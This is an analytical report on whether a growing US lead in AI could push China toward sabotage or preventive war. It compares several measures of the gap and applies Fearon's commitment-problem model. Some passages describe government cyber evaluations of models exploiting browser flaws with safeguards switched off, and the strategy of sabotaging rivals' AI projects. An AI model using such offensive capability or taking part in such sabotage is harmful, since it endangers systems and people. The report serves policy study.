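# Could a widening US-China AI gap destabilise the race and provoke a more aggressive China?

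## The question and the terms it turns on

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and American companies have so far built the most capable systems. The leading American laboratories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.AI and Alibaba's AI division. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) observes that private investment pays for much of the American effort, while state planning steers much of the Chinese one. Both governments nevertheless treat the outcome as a matter of national power. Donald Trump said in September 2026 that whoever wins AI wins. Mint (2026) reported the same month that Xi Jinping has said AI will determine whether China can compete globally.

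The frontier means the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time. China's distance from it can be measured as a capability gap or as a lag. The capability gap is the difference between what the best American and the best Chinese systems can do. The lag is the number of months Chinese systems take to match what American systems could already do. The two need not move together, because a six-month lag means a larger capability gap when progress is fast. Analysts generally put Chinese laboratories some months behind but disagree about whether the distance is growing. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that China is closing it.

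Much of that distance is due to compute, the chips and computing time that developers need to train and run AI systems. China does not control the supply chain for the best chips. American firms such as Nvidia design them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Washington has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). The effect of these restrictions depends on what chips China can make itself. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) cites an analysis that puts the computing power of Huawei's 2026 chip output at 4% of Nvidia's, falling to 2% in 2027.

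Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories and wants tighter controls, so its account calls for some caution. But Kyle Chan, a China technology specialist at Brookings, agrees that in the short term the controls limit how large a model Chinese laboratories can train. He adds that they have also pushed Beijing to try to reproduce the whole semiconductor industry at home, which no country has managed. The controls also have gaps. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with helping to send restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese customers (he has pleaded not guilty), and lawmakers in Washington say Chinese firms rent computing power abroad to get round the rules.

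The controls make the question harder to study. Washington is deliberately causing part of the gap, and Xi complained in July 2026 about placing one country's security over that of others. When Beijing retaliates, it is often unclear whether it is reacting to the gap or to the controls.

### The claim and its rivals

This report examines the claim that a large or fast-growing American lead at the AI frontier would push Beijing towards riskier responses than it would choose if it were close behind. *Before parity*, a spring 2026 essay in China Books Review, puts it this way: "The further behind China perceives itself to be, the greater its incentives for sabotage."

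The essay offers little argument for that line. Karl Mueller argues it more fully in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the think tank RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He suggests that leaders who expected that falling too far behind could threaten their state's survival, or its standing as a leading power, might see strong reasons to attack the leading country to stop its progress. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains why the size of the gap might matter more with AI than with most technologies. An early lead can speed up the next round of development, until those behind have practically no way to catch up for as long as the growth continues. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) concludes that if Chinese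 leaders think this way, the United States should hold back for its own sake, since a preventive war with a near-peer would probably do it enormous harm.

Anthropic argues nearly the opposite. It wants the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and it regards a neck-and-neck race as the destabilising outcome. In a close race, it argues, companies would rush models out and governments would hesitate to regulate them. A larger lead, it says, would let Americans be more cautious and put them in a stronger position to talk to Beijing about safety. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the institute GovAI, recounts asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. She got no clear answer, but concluded from the policies they favoured that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better".

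The two positions could both be right. Anthropic's case rests mostly on how American companies and officials would behave with a comfortable lead, while the claim examined here is about how Beijing would behave without one. A wide American lead might make American laboratories more careful and Chinese security officials more desperate at the same time.

Another rival view holds that China is not in this race and would react little to losing it, because its leaders are, in Chan's phrase, "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", more interested in putting AI into factories and hospitals than in being first to match the human mind. Even calling the competition a "race" makes an assumption about it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend not to class the competition as a whole as an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a particular weapon,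 though they accept that it could include an arms race in military AI.

### What "destabilise" can mean

Warnings that a lead would destabilise relations refer to at least three different dangers, and evidence for one is often used to support another.

Crisis instability is a stronger incentive to use force once a confrontation has begun. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe one route to it in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Nuclear deterrence requires that each side be able to retaliate after a first strike. If AI let one side locate the other's submarines and missiles, or let autonomous weapons destroy the other's command posts before it could respond, the weaker side would have reason to keep its missiles close to hair-trigger alert and to take even ambiguous warnings seriously. James Fearon, in the RAND collection, doubts that any AI could give an attacker enough confidence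 in a first strike, since the defender can use decoys and move its launchers at random, and nobody can test such a strike in advance. He may well be right, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that even an unfounded fear of attack can make leaders quick to use force.

Some crisis dangers could arise even if neither country were ahead in AI. One is that states could mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation, according to a warning published by Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre in Beijing.

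Race pressure means a stronger incentive to speed up and neglect safety. Miles Brundage, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, offers some evidence that it already exists. By 2025, AI companies were allowing a few days to a few weeks for outside testing of a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. He concedes that better-organised testing explains part of the change. His evidence comes from rivalry between companies, most of them American, so it shows that competition shortens testing, but not what effect a gap between countries has. A wider gap could plausibly let the leader slow down while the follower takes more risks.

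Rupture is a breakdown of political and economic relations, through export bans, sanctions, withheld supplies or abandoned talks. It can happen without laboratories skipping tests or either country deploying forces. Of the three dangers, it is the easiest to observe, and the recent record is mixed. The United States has restricted imports of Chinese humanoid robots, and China used its dominance in critical minerals as leverage in the 2025 tariff dispute. Yet Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to open a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

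### A ladder of responses

"Riskier responses" is just as loose a phrase. In rough order of danger, a state that has fallen behind can choose among these:

1. Faster development. It spends more, builds its own chips and sets its laboratories to catching up. After Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that finds and exploits software flaws, Beijing pressed Chinese companies to match it, and Z.AI claimed in August 2026 to have done so.
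2. Copying and theft. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to reproduce some of its abilities. Developers use it routinely, and the quarrel concerns doing it without permission. Washington accuses half a dozen Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", a charge Beijing calls unfounded. Chip smuggling and the theft of trade secrets also belong here.
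3. Economic coercion. It withholds goods the leader needs. China controls roughly 80% of several critical layers of the supply chain for humanoid robots, including rare-earth magnets.
4. Sabotage. It damages the leader's AI projects by means it hopes to deny, such as cyberattacks on data centres, tampering with models or power supplies, or attacks on researchers. Some strategists expect any bid for AI dominance to meet this response, a condition they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).
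5. Armed force. It fires missiles at data centres or chip foundries, or goes to war over something that bears on AI, most obviously Taiwan.

Faster development is ordinary competition, and so is much copying and economic pressure. States that are ahead do these things too. American laboratories are developing AI as fast as they can, and an export ban is a form of economic coercion. So a Chinese company caught distilling an American model is very little evidence that Beijing would bomb a data centre.

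Copying might even be weak evidence against sabotage, because the two could be alternatives. Mueller raises the possibility that Beijing will act as a "fast follower", content to let Americans reach the breakthrough and confident of putting it to better use. A government with that plan would prioritise espionage, and sabotage would hold back the technology it meant to copy.

Some of the steps do connect. An intruder who can steal files from a laboratory's network may also be able to corrupt them, and *Before parity* cites China's record of placing cyberweapons in foreign systems ahead of any conflict. Such access shows what China could do, but we need separate evidence that its leaders would be willing to do it. Sabotage is also the hardest response to deter. Mueller argues that great powers can see that a major war would do them great harm, whereas a small, deniable attack may look easy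 and safe, and it can still escalate. If a widening gap does provoke China into anything more aggressive than ordinary competition, covert sabotage is the most likely form.

### Preventive action and what it would aim to prevent

Preventive action means acting now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Pre-emption means striking first because an attack seems imminent. Mueller notes that pre-emptive war may be lawful, while preventive war usually is not. His definition of preventive attack covers cyberattacks as well as armed force but excludes the tools of normal peaceful competition, so it includes sabotage but not faster development. Usage varies even within the RAND collection. Brundage uses "preemptive war" for what Mueller would call preventive war, in which a state attacks so that another never obtains some intolerable AI capability.

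The claim about China concerns prevention, because an American laboratory close to a breakthrough is not an imminent attack. Brundage suggests the distinction might blur if AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, because a government might then feel that it had as little time to decide as it would under the threat of imminent attack.

Accounts of what such a government would be trying to prevent usually begin with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Definitions differ slightly. Rendall and colleagues say it must match the most competent humans, and Mueller says it must be able to improve itself. R. David Edelman, a former White House official who spoke alongside Chan, thinks one could argue that some form of AGI already exists. Forecasts differ far more. Writing for the same collection in 2025, Brundage expected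 AI to outdo people at almost every economically valuable computer task by the end of 2027, Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and Sarah Kreps thought it was 15 to 30 years away. A government that shared Kreps's estimate would have little reason to run risks now.

Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Strategists worry most about reaching it through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and each improvement helps produce the next. A lead of a few months at the start of that process might become a very large capability gap by the end. The idea has serious backers in China too. Tang Jie, co-founder of Z.AI, told his staff in July 2026 that the company would spend two years working on systems that can improve themselves.

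A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on every rival. Researchers disagree about whether AI could ever provide one. Fearon thinks it could not, at least against a country with well-protected nuclear forces, because neither better weapons nor a richer economy would let an attacker safely invade it. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone can judge what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear arsenal. They think a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself quickly. Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, and they may believe in a decisive advantage that no technology could deliver. For predicting China's conduct, those beliefs probably matter more than whether AI could actually provide such an advantage.

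## How large the gap is and whether it is widening

The risk that a widening gap provokes Beijing arises only if the American lead is growing or Chinese leaders believe it is. Press reports disagreed about the trend in late 2026. In October, The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* put the lead at 3%, a record low. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put it at up to nine months and growing. The lead may have changed in between, but most of the disagreement comes from the two articles measuring different things.

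### Months behind

The best Chinese AI models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The lag ranged from four to 14 months, and every top-scoring model in that period was American. Epoch combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It defines the lag on a given day as the time since the leading American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model available that day, treating scores within one point as equal.

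The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 had topped the index for roughly a year, longer than any model since. For most of that period, the lag grew by a day every day even though no American model had improved on GPT-4's score, so a long lag doesn't have to mean that the leader is pulling away. The lag also drops suddenly whenever a good Chinese model comes out, so a figure from just after a release makes China look closer than it usually is.

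Epoch AI's newer figure compares open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. This is a rough proxy for comparing China with the United States, because most leading Chinese models are open and the American frontier models are closed, though Alibaba also keeps some of its largest models closed. Epoch AI found that open models trailed by an average of four months from January to late May 2026, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

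Epoch's four-month estimate of the lag is generous to open models. Epoch recalculates the index many times on resampled scores, and it counts an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model comes out ahead in just 5% of those recalculations. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag becomes six months. Comparing the four-month figure with the older seven-month average therefore doesn't show that China has nearly halved its lag.

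The American government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested until then, about eight months behind. Its method comes from exam scoring. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

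CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, which puts the models on one scale. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times higher.

DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old. V4 Pro did worse on tests that DeepSeek left out of its report. One was PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

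CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes rules on Chinese access to chips, so it is hardly neutral. But it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and its next finding was more favourable to China. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model, released in June, level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

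Hacking ability matters more than most skills here because it bears directly on sabotage. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked it since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

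Moonshot AI released a stronger model, Kimi K3, on 16 July, and British and American government institutes tested it together. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models between steps 28 and 29, though K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the engine behind the Chrome browser. The best American models used about 20 of them to run code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, but K3 never did. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the results compare K3 with what American laboratories have, which is more than they let the public use.

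In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch's Alexander Barry estimates that Z.ai's August model, GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind the closed frontier. That is the top of AISI's range, but the two institutes use different tests, so the comparison is not enough to conclude that the cyber lag has started growing again.

### How a constant lag can hide a growing gap

The capability gap between American and Chinese laboratories can widen even if the time lag between them stays constant. For example, if Chinese laboratories always reach a given level four months after American ones and the frontier gains 15 index points a year, the capability gap is 15 × 4/12 = 5 points. If progress speeds up to 30 points a year, the same lag produces a gap of 10 points. At a steady pace, the gap is the lag in years multiplied by the points the frontier gains each year, so it grows whenever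 the pace rises faster than the lag shrinks.

The pace of AI progress has risen once on Epoch AI's index, by 90% in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived (models that work through a problem in steps before they answer). Since September 2024, the frontier has gained a steady 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Acceleration is therefore not currently widening the gap on this index, though AI that automates AI research could change that.

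Epoch measured a larger gap than the 5 points in the example. In the first five months of 2026, the best open model trailed by an average of 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. At 14 points a year, 8 points is almost seven months of progress, which is another reason to think the four-month estimate understates China's lag.

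Subtracting the scores in Epoch's tables gives only a rough measure of how the gap has changed, because the tables come from slightly different editions of the index.

| Date | Leading American model | A leading Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 (126) | Yi-34B (117) | about 9 |
| January 2025 | o1 (143) | DeepSeek-R1 (139) | about 3 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (154) | Qwen3-Max (145) | about 9 |
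| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (159) | Kimi K2.6 (152) | about 8 |

Anyone who starts counting in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 shook the stock markets, finds that the capability gap more than doubled within a year. Anyone who starts in late 2023 finds hardly any change. Each score also has a margin of error of a few points, about as large as the entire gap of January 2025. The widening during 2025 looks real to me only in the loose sense that several models on each side

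 scored close to the ones in the table by that December.

### Percentages, votes and ranks

The 3% figure comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, and compares scores on a single benchmark, LiveBench. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The gap in the same series was 15% earlier in 2026, 9% in May and, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), 6% in June.

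A small difference in test scores can mask a large difference in capability, because models that can do most of a test bunch together near the top of it. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of competition maths problems and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on PortBench V4 Pro managed little more than half of GPT-5.5's score. A 3% difference on LiveBench is therefore compatible with a lag of many months. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg analyst behind the LiveBench figure, cautions that such rankings shift. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

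Much of the excitement over Kimi K3 in July rested on votes. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. Votes show what users like, on tasks short enough for them to judge. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on only 12, by the count of scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

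A few days after Kimi K3's release, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Chow's newspaper belongs to Alibaba, as the article discloses, and Alibaba had also just released a new model. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, went further and titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But he also told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on." K3 was well behind in the joint cyber tests published the next day.

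K3 ranked third in July on the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. It fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models. A rank shows how many models are ahead, not how far ahead they are, and one company can push a rival down two places by releasing two models. The fall shows how quickly American laboratories overtook K3, but it is poor evidence of the size of the gap.

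### Compute, adoption and unreleased models

The United States has a very large advantage in the compute used to train models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, its January 2026 model. Epoch's estimates are about 11 times higher for GPT-5 and about 86 times higher for xAI's Grok 4, though it labels both speculative. Yet Kimi K2.5, which came out six months after Grok 4, scores slightly higher on the capabilities index. *GLM-5.3*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, describes it as odd that American companies have "such a commanding resource lead" and still cannot pull away.

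Part of the explanation may be that such figures cover only the training of one model. They omit the experiments that came before it, the computing needed to serve its users, and any work that a Chinese developer saved by distilling a stronger model. A national total would also have to include chips that Chinese firms rent abroad or buy from smugglers, which are hard to count. The chips themselves are easier to compare. Tom's Hardware puts Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT at 2 petaflops (2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) in the low-precision arithmetic that suits running models, compared with 50 for Nvidia's Rubin. The Ascend also has half as much memory. Together with the forecast in Anthropic's policy paper that Huawei's output will halve relative to Nvidia's by 2027, this comparison suggests that the compute gap is growing.

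Adoption is the extent to which people and companies use AI. Chinese developers compete well on adoption because their models are cheap. K3 cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8, which it outranked on Arena. Lea expects Chinese models to gain more market share but thinks the industry may not make a profit until 2030. A country can lead in adoption with models that are months old, so these figures are weak evidence about the frontier, though they may matter more for economic strength.

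Nearly all the capability figures exclude unreleased models. A forum comment from spring 2026, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, gives an example. Kimi K2.6 came out two months after Claude Opus 4.6 and scored slightly higher on Artificial Analysis's index, which suggests a lag of under two months. But Anthropic was already running its stronger Mythos model internally in February, while Moonshot had probably finished K2.6 only a couple of weeks before releasing it. Allowing for this, the commenter estimates the true lag at about six months. That is one person's estimate, but Epoch also warns that its figures may understate the gap because leading laboratories sometimes hold back their best models.

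Unreleased models are also the most likely to alarm Beijing. Laboratories can use them for AI research before anyone outside has seen them. Chinese officials cannot test these models and have to guess how good they are, and a security service may well overestimate them.

### The reports side by side

Most of the year's headlines described the overall gap using just one of these measures. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), for example, is based entirely on AISI's cyber figures.

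| Source and date | Direction | What it reported | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, July 2026 | Closing | Kimi K3 erased the lead | User votes |
| Semafor, August 2026 | Closing | 4 to 7 months | Lag on cyber tasks |
| The Straits Times, October 2026 | Closing | 3%, down from 15% | Scores on one benchmark |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Growing slightly | 4 months, up from 3 | Lag of open models on an index |
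| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Growing | Up to 9 months | Outlet's own projection |

The most recent report, from November, puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points on Artificial Analysis's index and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. Part of that 18-point gap reflects a change in method, because Artificial Analysis had added tests in the preceding weeks on which Chinese models do worse, as Tom's Hardware acknowledges. In August, GLM-5.3 had scored 60 on an earlier version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis's *GLM-5.3 (max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. The 13-point difference between that score and Kimi K3.1 Pro's does not mean that Chinese models became less capable during the autumn.

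The nine months are a projection too. Tom's Hardware starts from a September estimate of three to six months by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and adds the widening it expects if American laboratories succeed in blocking distillation. It also cites an Epoch finding of six to seven months for "intelligence", which appears to be Barry's finding on cyber. Its reasons for expecting a wider gap are stronger than its support for the nine-month figure. Washington has tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese firms through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases because it lacks computing power. If these constraints continue, their effect should show up in the 2027 evaluations.

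### Why China can look closer than it tests

Qian argues that many Americans' reasons for thinking China is catching up have little to do with tests of frontier models. She lists six beliefs behind this view, three about AI's inputs (talent, electricity and data) and three about its results (commercial success, the use of open-weight models, and the spread of AI through the economy). She says people who hold these beliefs mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole picture.

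Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, although some famous researchers, such as Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, have returned to China. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power cannot make up for a lack of chips.

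Qian disputes the belief that surveillance and a closed internet give Chinese laboratories more data to train on. She argues that laboratories in both countries use much the same web pages for pre-training, the first stage of training, and that only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese. Progress also depends increasingly on post-training, the later stage that teaches a model particular skills, where raw data is of little use. She cites an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of compute at OpenAI and Anthropic will have risen from about 5% in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026.

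Her argument about outputs is simpler. Americans reason that because China is good at something else, such as putting AI to use, the United States must keep its one advantage at the frontier. That may be a reason to want a lead, but it doesn't show that the lead is shrinking.

Qian is convincing about the next year or two, but over a decade talent and electricity could matter a good deal if China solves its chip problem. She also says that Epoch's index shows China "nowhere close to catching up", which is strong wording for a lag of several months. The beliefs she examines are American, but a widening gap would provoke Beijing only if Chinese leaders noticed it. The public message in China has been that the gap is narrowing. On 9 October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) repeated the 3% figure.

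### Whether the premise holds

The US lead in compute is very large and probably growing, but the evidence that the capability gap is widening is mixed. The gap in index points grew during 2025, then stayed at about 8 points through the spring of 2026, no larger than in late 2023. China's time lag shows no clear upward trend, and on cyber tasks it shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. There have since been signs that the gap is widening again, but they come from a ranking that changed its method and from restrictions whose effects have not yet appeared in tests.

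In late 2026, China was roughly four to eight months behind the United States on released models, and possibly further behind on unreleased ones. The American lead in capability has not yet grown fast for long, so China's conduct in 2025 and 2026 is only a weak test of the claim that a fast-growing lead makes Beijing dangerous. That claim is mostly a prediction about what would happen if the compute gap, or a sudden acceleration at the frontier, made the capability gap much larger.

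## Why a state that is falling behind might act early

A government that can bargain with a stronger rival should rarely want to attack it, because war destroys things both sides value and some settlement should leave both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers, the commitment problem, explains why a government might fear a growing gap more than a large but stable one.

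### The promise a rising state cannot make

Suppose one state is growing stronger and its rival knows it. The rival would accept today's terms if it could be sure they would last. But the rising state will be able to demand more later, and no court or world government can hold it to an earlier promise. The rival will then have to give way, because fighting will be a worse option than it is now. If it expects to lose enough this way, it may prefer to fight while its chances are still good. The commitment problem is that the rising state cannot bind itself not to exploit its later power.

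Fearon argues that a declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, so it may act early even if it does not expect an attack. Beijing could have the same motive if it expected an America with far better AI to get its way on Taiwan, trade and technology, even if it did not believe the United States planned to invade or disarm it.

In Fearon's model, two governments can end up at war even when each knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants. Better intelligence and franker talks help prevent wars that start from bluff or miscalculation, which Fearon treats as a separate problem, but they do not remove a declining state's reason to act early.

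*Please don't win the AI race*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reverses the roles for American readers. In its scenario, China's public models are about six months ahead, informants report rumours of far better ones nearing completion, and Beijing refuses to discuss AI governance. Members of Congress begin to realise a conflict with China might be winnable now but perhaps not for much longer. The scenario is not evidence of what Chinese leaders think, but it makes the reasoning harder to dismiss as peculiar to autocrats.

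### When fighting now beats waiting

Fearon's model has two states sharing a benefit worth 1 in every period, for ever. In each period the rising state proposes a division, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. Whoever wins a war keeps the whole benefit from then on. The rising state would win with probability p₁ now and with the higher probability p₂ from the next period onwards. The declining state fights now if

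(1 − p₁)/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d · max(0, (1 − p₂)/(1 − d) − c).

The left side is the value to the declining state of fighting now. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is how much a benefit one period away is worth compared with the same benefit today. If d is 0.9, owning the whole benefit for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times as much as owning it for one period. The declining state wins the whole benefit with probability 1 − p₁ and incurs c, its one-off cost of war.

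The right side is the most the declining state could get by waiting. The 1 is this period's entire benefit, the most the rising state could offer while it is still weak. From the next period on, the rising state will offer just enough to prevent a war, so the declining state gets only what fighting would be worth to it by then. The max(0, …) keeps that amount from falling below zero, because the rising state cannot take more than the entire benefit.

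With d = 0.9 and p₁ = 0.5, the results depend on p₂ and c as follows.

| Later chance of winning for the rising state (p₂) | Cost of war (c) | Fighting now | Waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 4 | 1 | War |
| 0.55 | 1 | 4 | 4.15 | Peace |
| 0.9 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Peace |

In the first row, fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If the declining state waits, a war will be worth only 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0, so it can expect nothing after the current period. In the second row, a later war would still be worth 0.45 × 10 − 1 = 3.5, or 3.15 today. Adding this period's 1 makes waiting worth 4.15, slightly more than fighting now. At this cost of war, the declining state does better by fighting now if p₂ is above about 0.57.

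Fearon writes the condition more compactly, as d·p₂ − p₁ > c(1 − d)². The two versions agree if a later war would still be worth something to the declining state. In the third row it would not be, and the compact version wrongly predicts war.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the rising state's chance of winning a war climbs from 0.5 to 0.9 in eight steps of 0.05, the declining state prefers to wait at every step. It ends up as weak as in the first row, but it never loses more in one period than the rising state can make up for. A constant gap never causes war in this model, however wide it is. If the rising state's chance is 0.9 from the start and stays there, fighting is worth 0 to the other state and waiting is worth up to 1.

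On Fearon's reasoning, a state has an incentive to act early when it expects to fall much further behind soon. This counts against the claim in China Books Review that China's incentives for sabotage grow the further behind it believes itself to be. A roughly steady gap, like the one Epoch AI measured through the spring of 2026, gives Beijing little reason to fight, but a sudden acceleration in American AI could give it a much stronger one.

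### How much the cost of war protects

The third row of the table is reassuring because a war between nuclear powers would do enormous damage, but that damage is a weaker deterrent to a government that plans far ahead. If d is 0.99, the whole prize is worth 100 instead of 10, and a one-off loss of 5 no longer prevents war, because fighting is worth 45 and waiting is worth 5.95.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) changes two of the assumptions. In his model, war permanently destroys a share s of the benefit, and the declining state makes the offers, so it keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting. If both states are very patient, the declining state fights only when its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than s/(1 − s). If war would destroy a fifth of the benefit, the rise must exceed 0.25. If war would destroy half, the rise must exceed 1, which is impossible.

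Nuclear war is probably better described as permanently destructive. The other assumption is harder to defend, because a dominant America might leave China very little of the benefit of avoiding war. In Fearon's version, where the rising state takes all of that benefit, even a small shift in power can justify war if the declining state is patient enough. So Beijing's decision could depend as much on how it expects a dominant America to treat it as on how large the gap becomes.

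Powell also gives a general rule that war follows when the shift in power over one period exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is everything there is to divide minus what each side could secure by force. He shows that the rule covers disputes over sources of power, such as strategic territory. Advanced chips are arguably another. Washington could offer China more chips to settle a dispute, but they would strengthen China in the next one, so Washington has reason to refuse a concession that might otherwise keep the peace.

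### From the odds of victory to AI

The model is hard to apply to AI because p₁ and p₂ are chances of winning a war, which AI benchmarks do not measure. A wider capability gap changes these chances only if better AI quickly makes a country stronger. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, published by Perry World House, argues that AGI would not bring easy victories, because armies adapt to whatever their enemies do, which limits what even a perfect intelligence could achieve. The paper concludes that policymakers who agree should have little reason to start a preventive war over AGI. Fearon himself has similar doubts about AI.

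*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's 1995 argument and finds a significant risk of war before any state reaches superintelligence. Disagreement is mostly about the size of p₂, the rising state's chance of winning a later war, which nobody can measure yet.

Timing is just as uncertain. The forum essay *Towards mutually assured cooperation* argues that people will probably recognise the moment when AI becomes decisive only in hindsight, so rivals have reason to act before it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from much the same uncertainty. It argues that it is hard to imagine a government starting a war when there is no obvious threshold at which to attack and intelligence about the other side's progress is unreliable.

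The RAND essay seems right about open war, where the harm is immediate and the benefit is uncertain. The other argument is more persuasive for cheap, deniable sabotage, because a government can risk acting on weak evidence if being wrong would do it little harm.

In Fearon's model, the declining state can only fight or accept, so sabotage is not an option. But the eight-step example suggests why sabotage might appeal, because slowing a rival's rise can be enough to make peace tolerable, even if the rival eventually becomes just as strong. The MAIM proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) relies on preventive sabotage of this kind.

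Beijing would also have to believe that a large shift was coming. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, expects China to follow American progress closely and thinks American laboratories probably lack the security to prevent this, according to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). If so, Chinese fears should roughly match the real danger. But IAPS adds that influential people in China appear more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence.

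That scepticism lowers the risk for now. If it proved mistaken, Chinese leaders might revise their view of p₂ all at once, which would have the same effect on their calculations as a sudden shift in power. They might also revise it too late to stop the United States.

### Why the leader may be the likelier attacker

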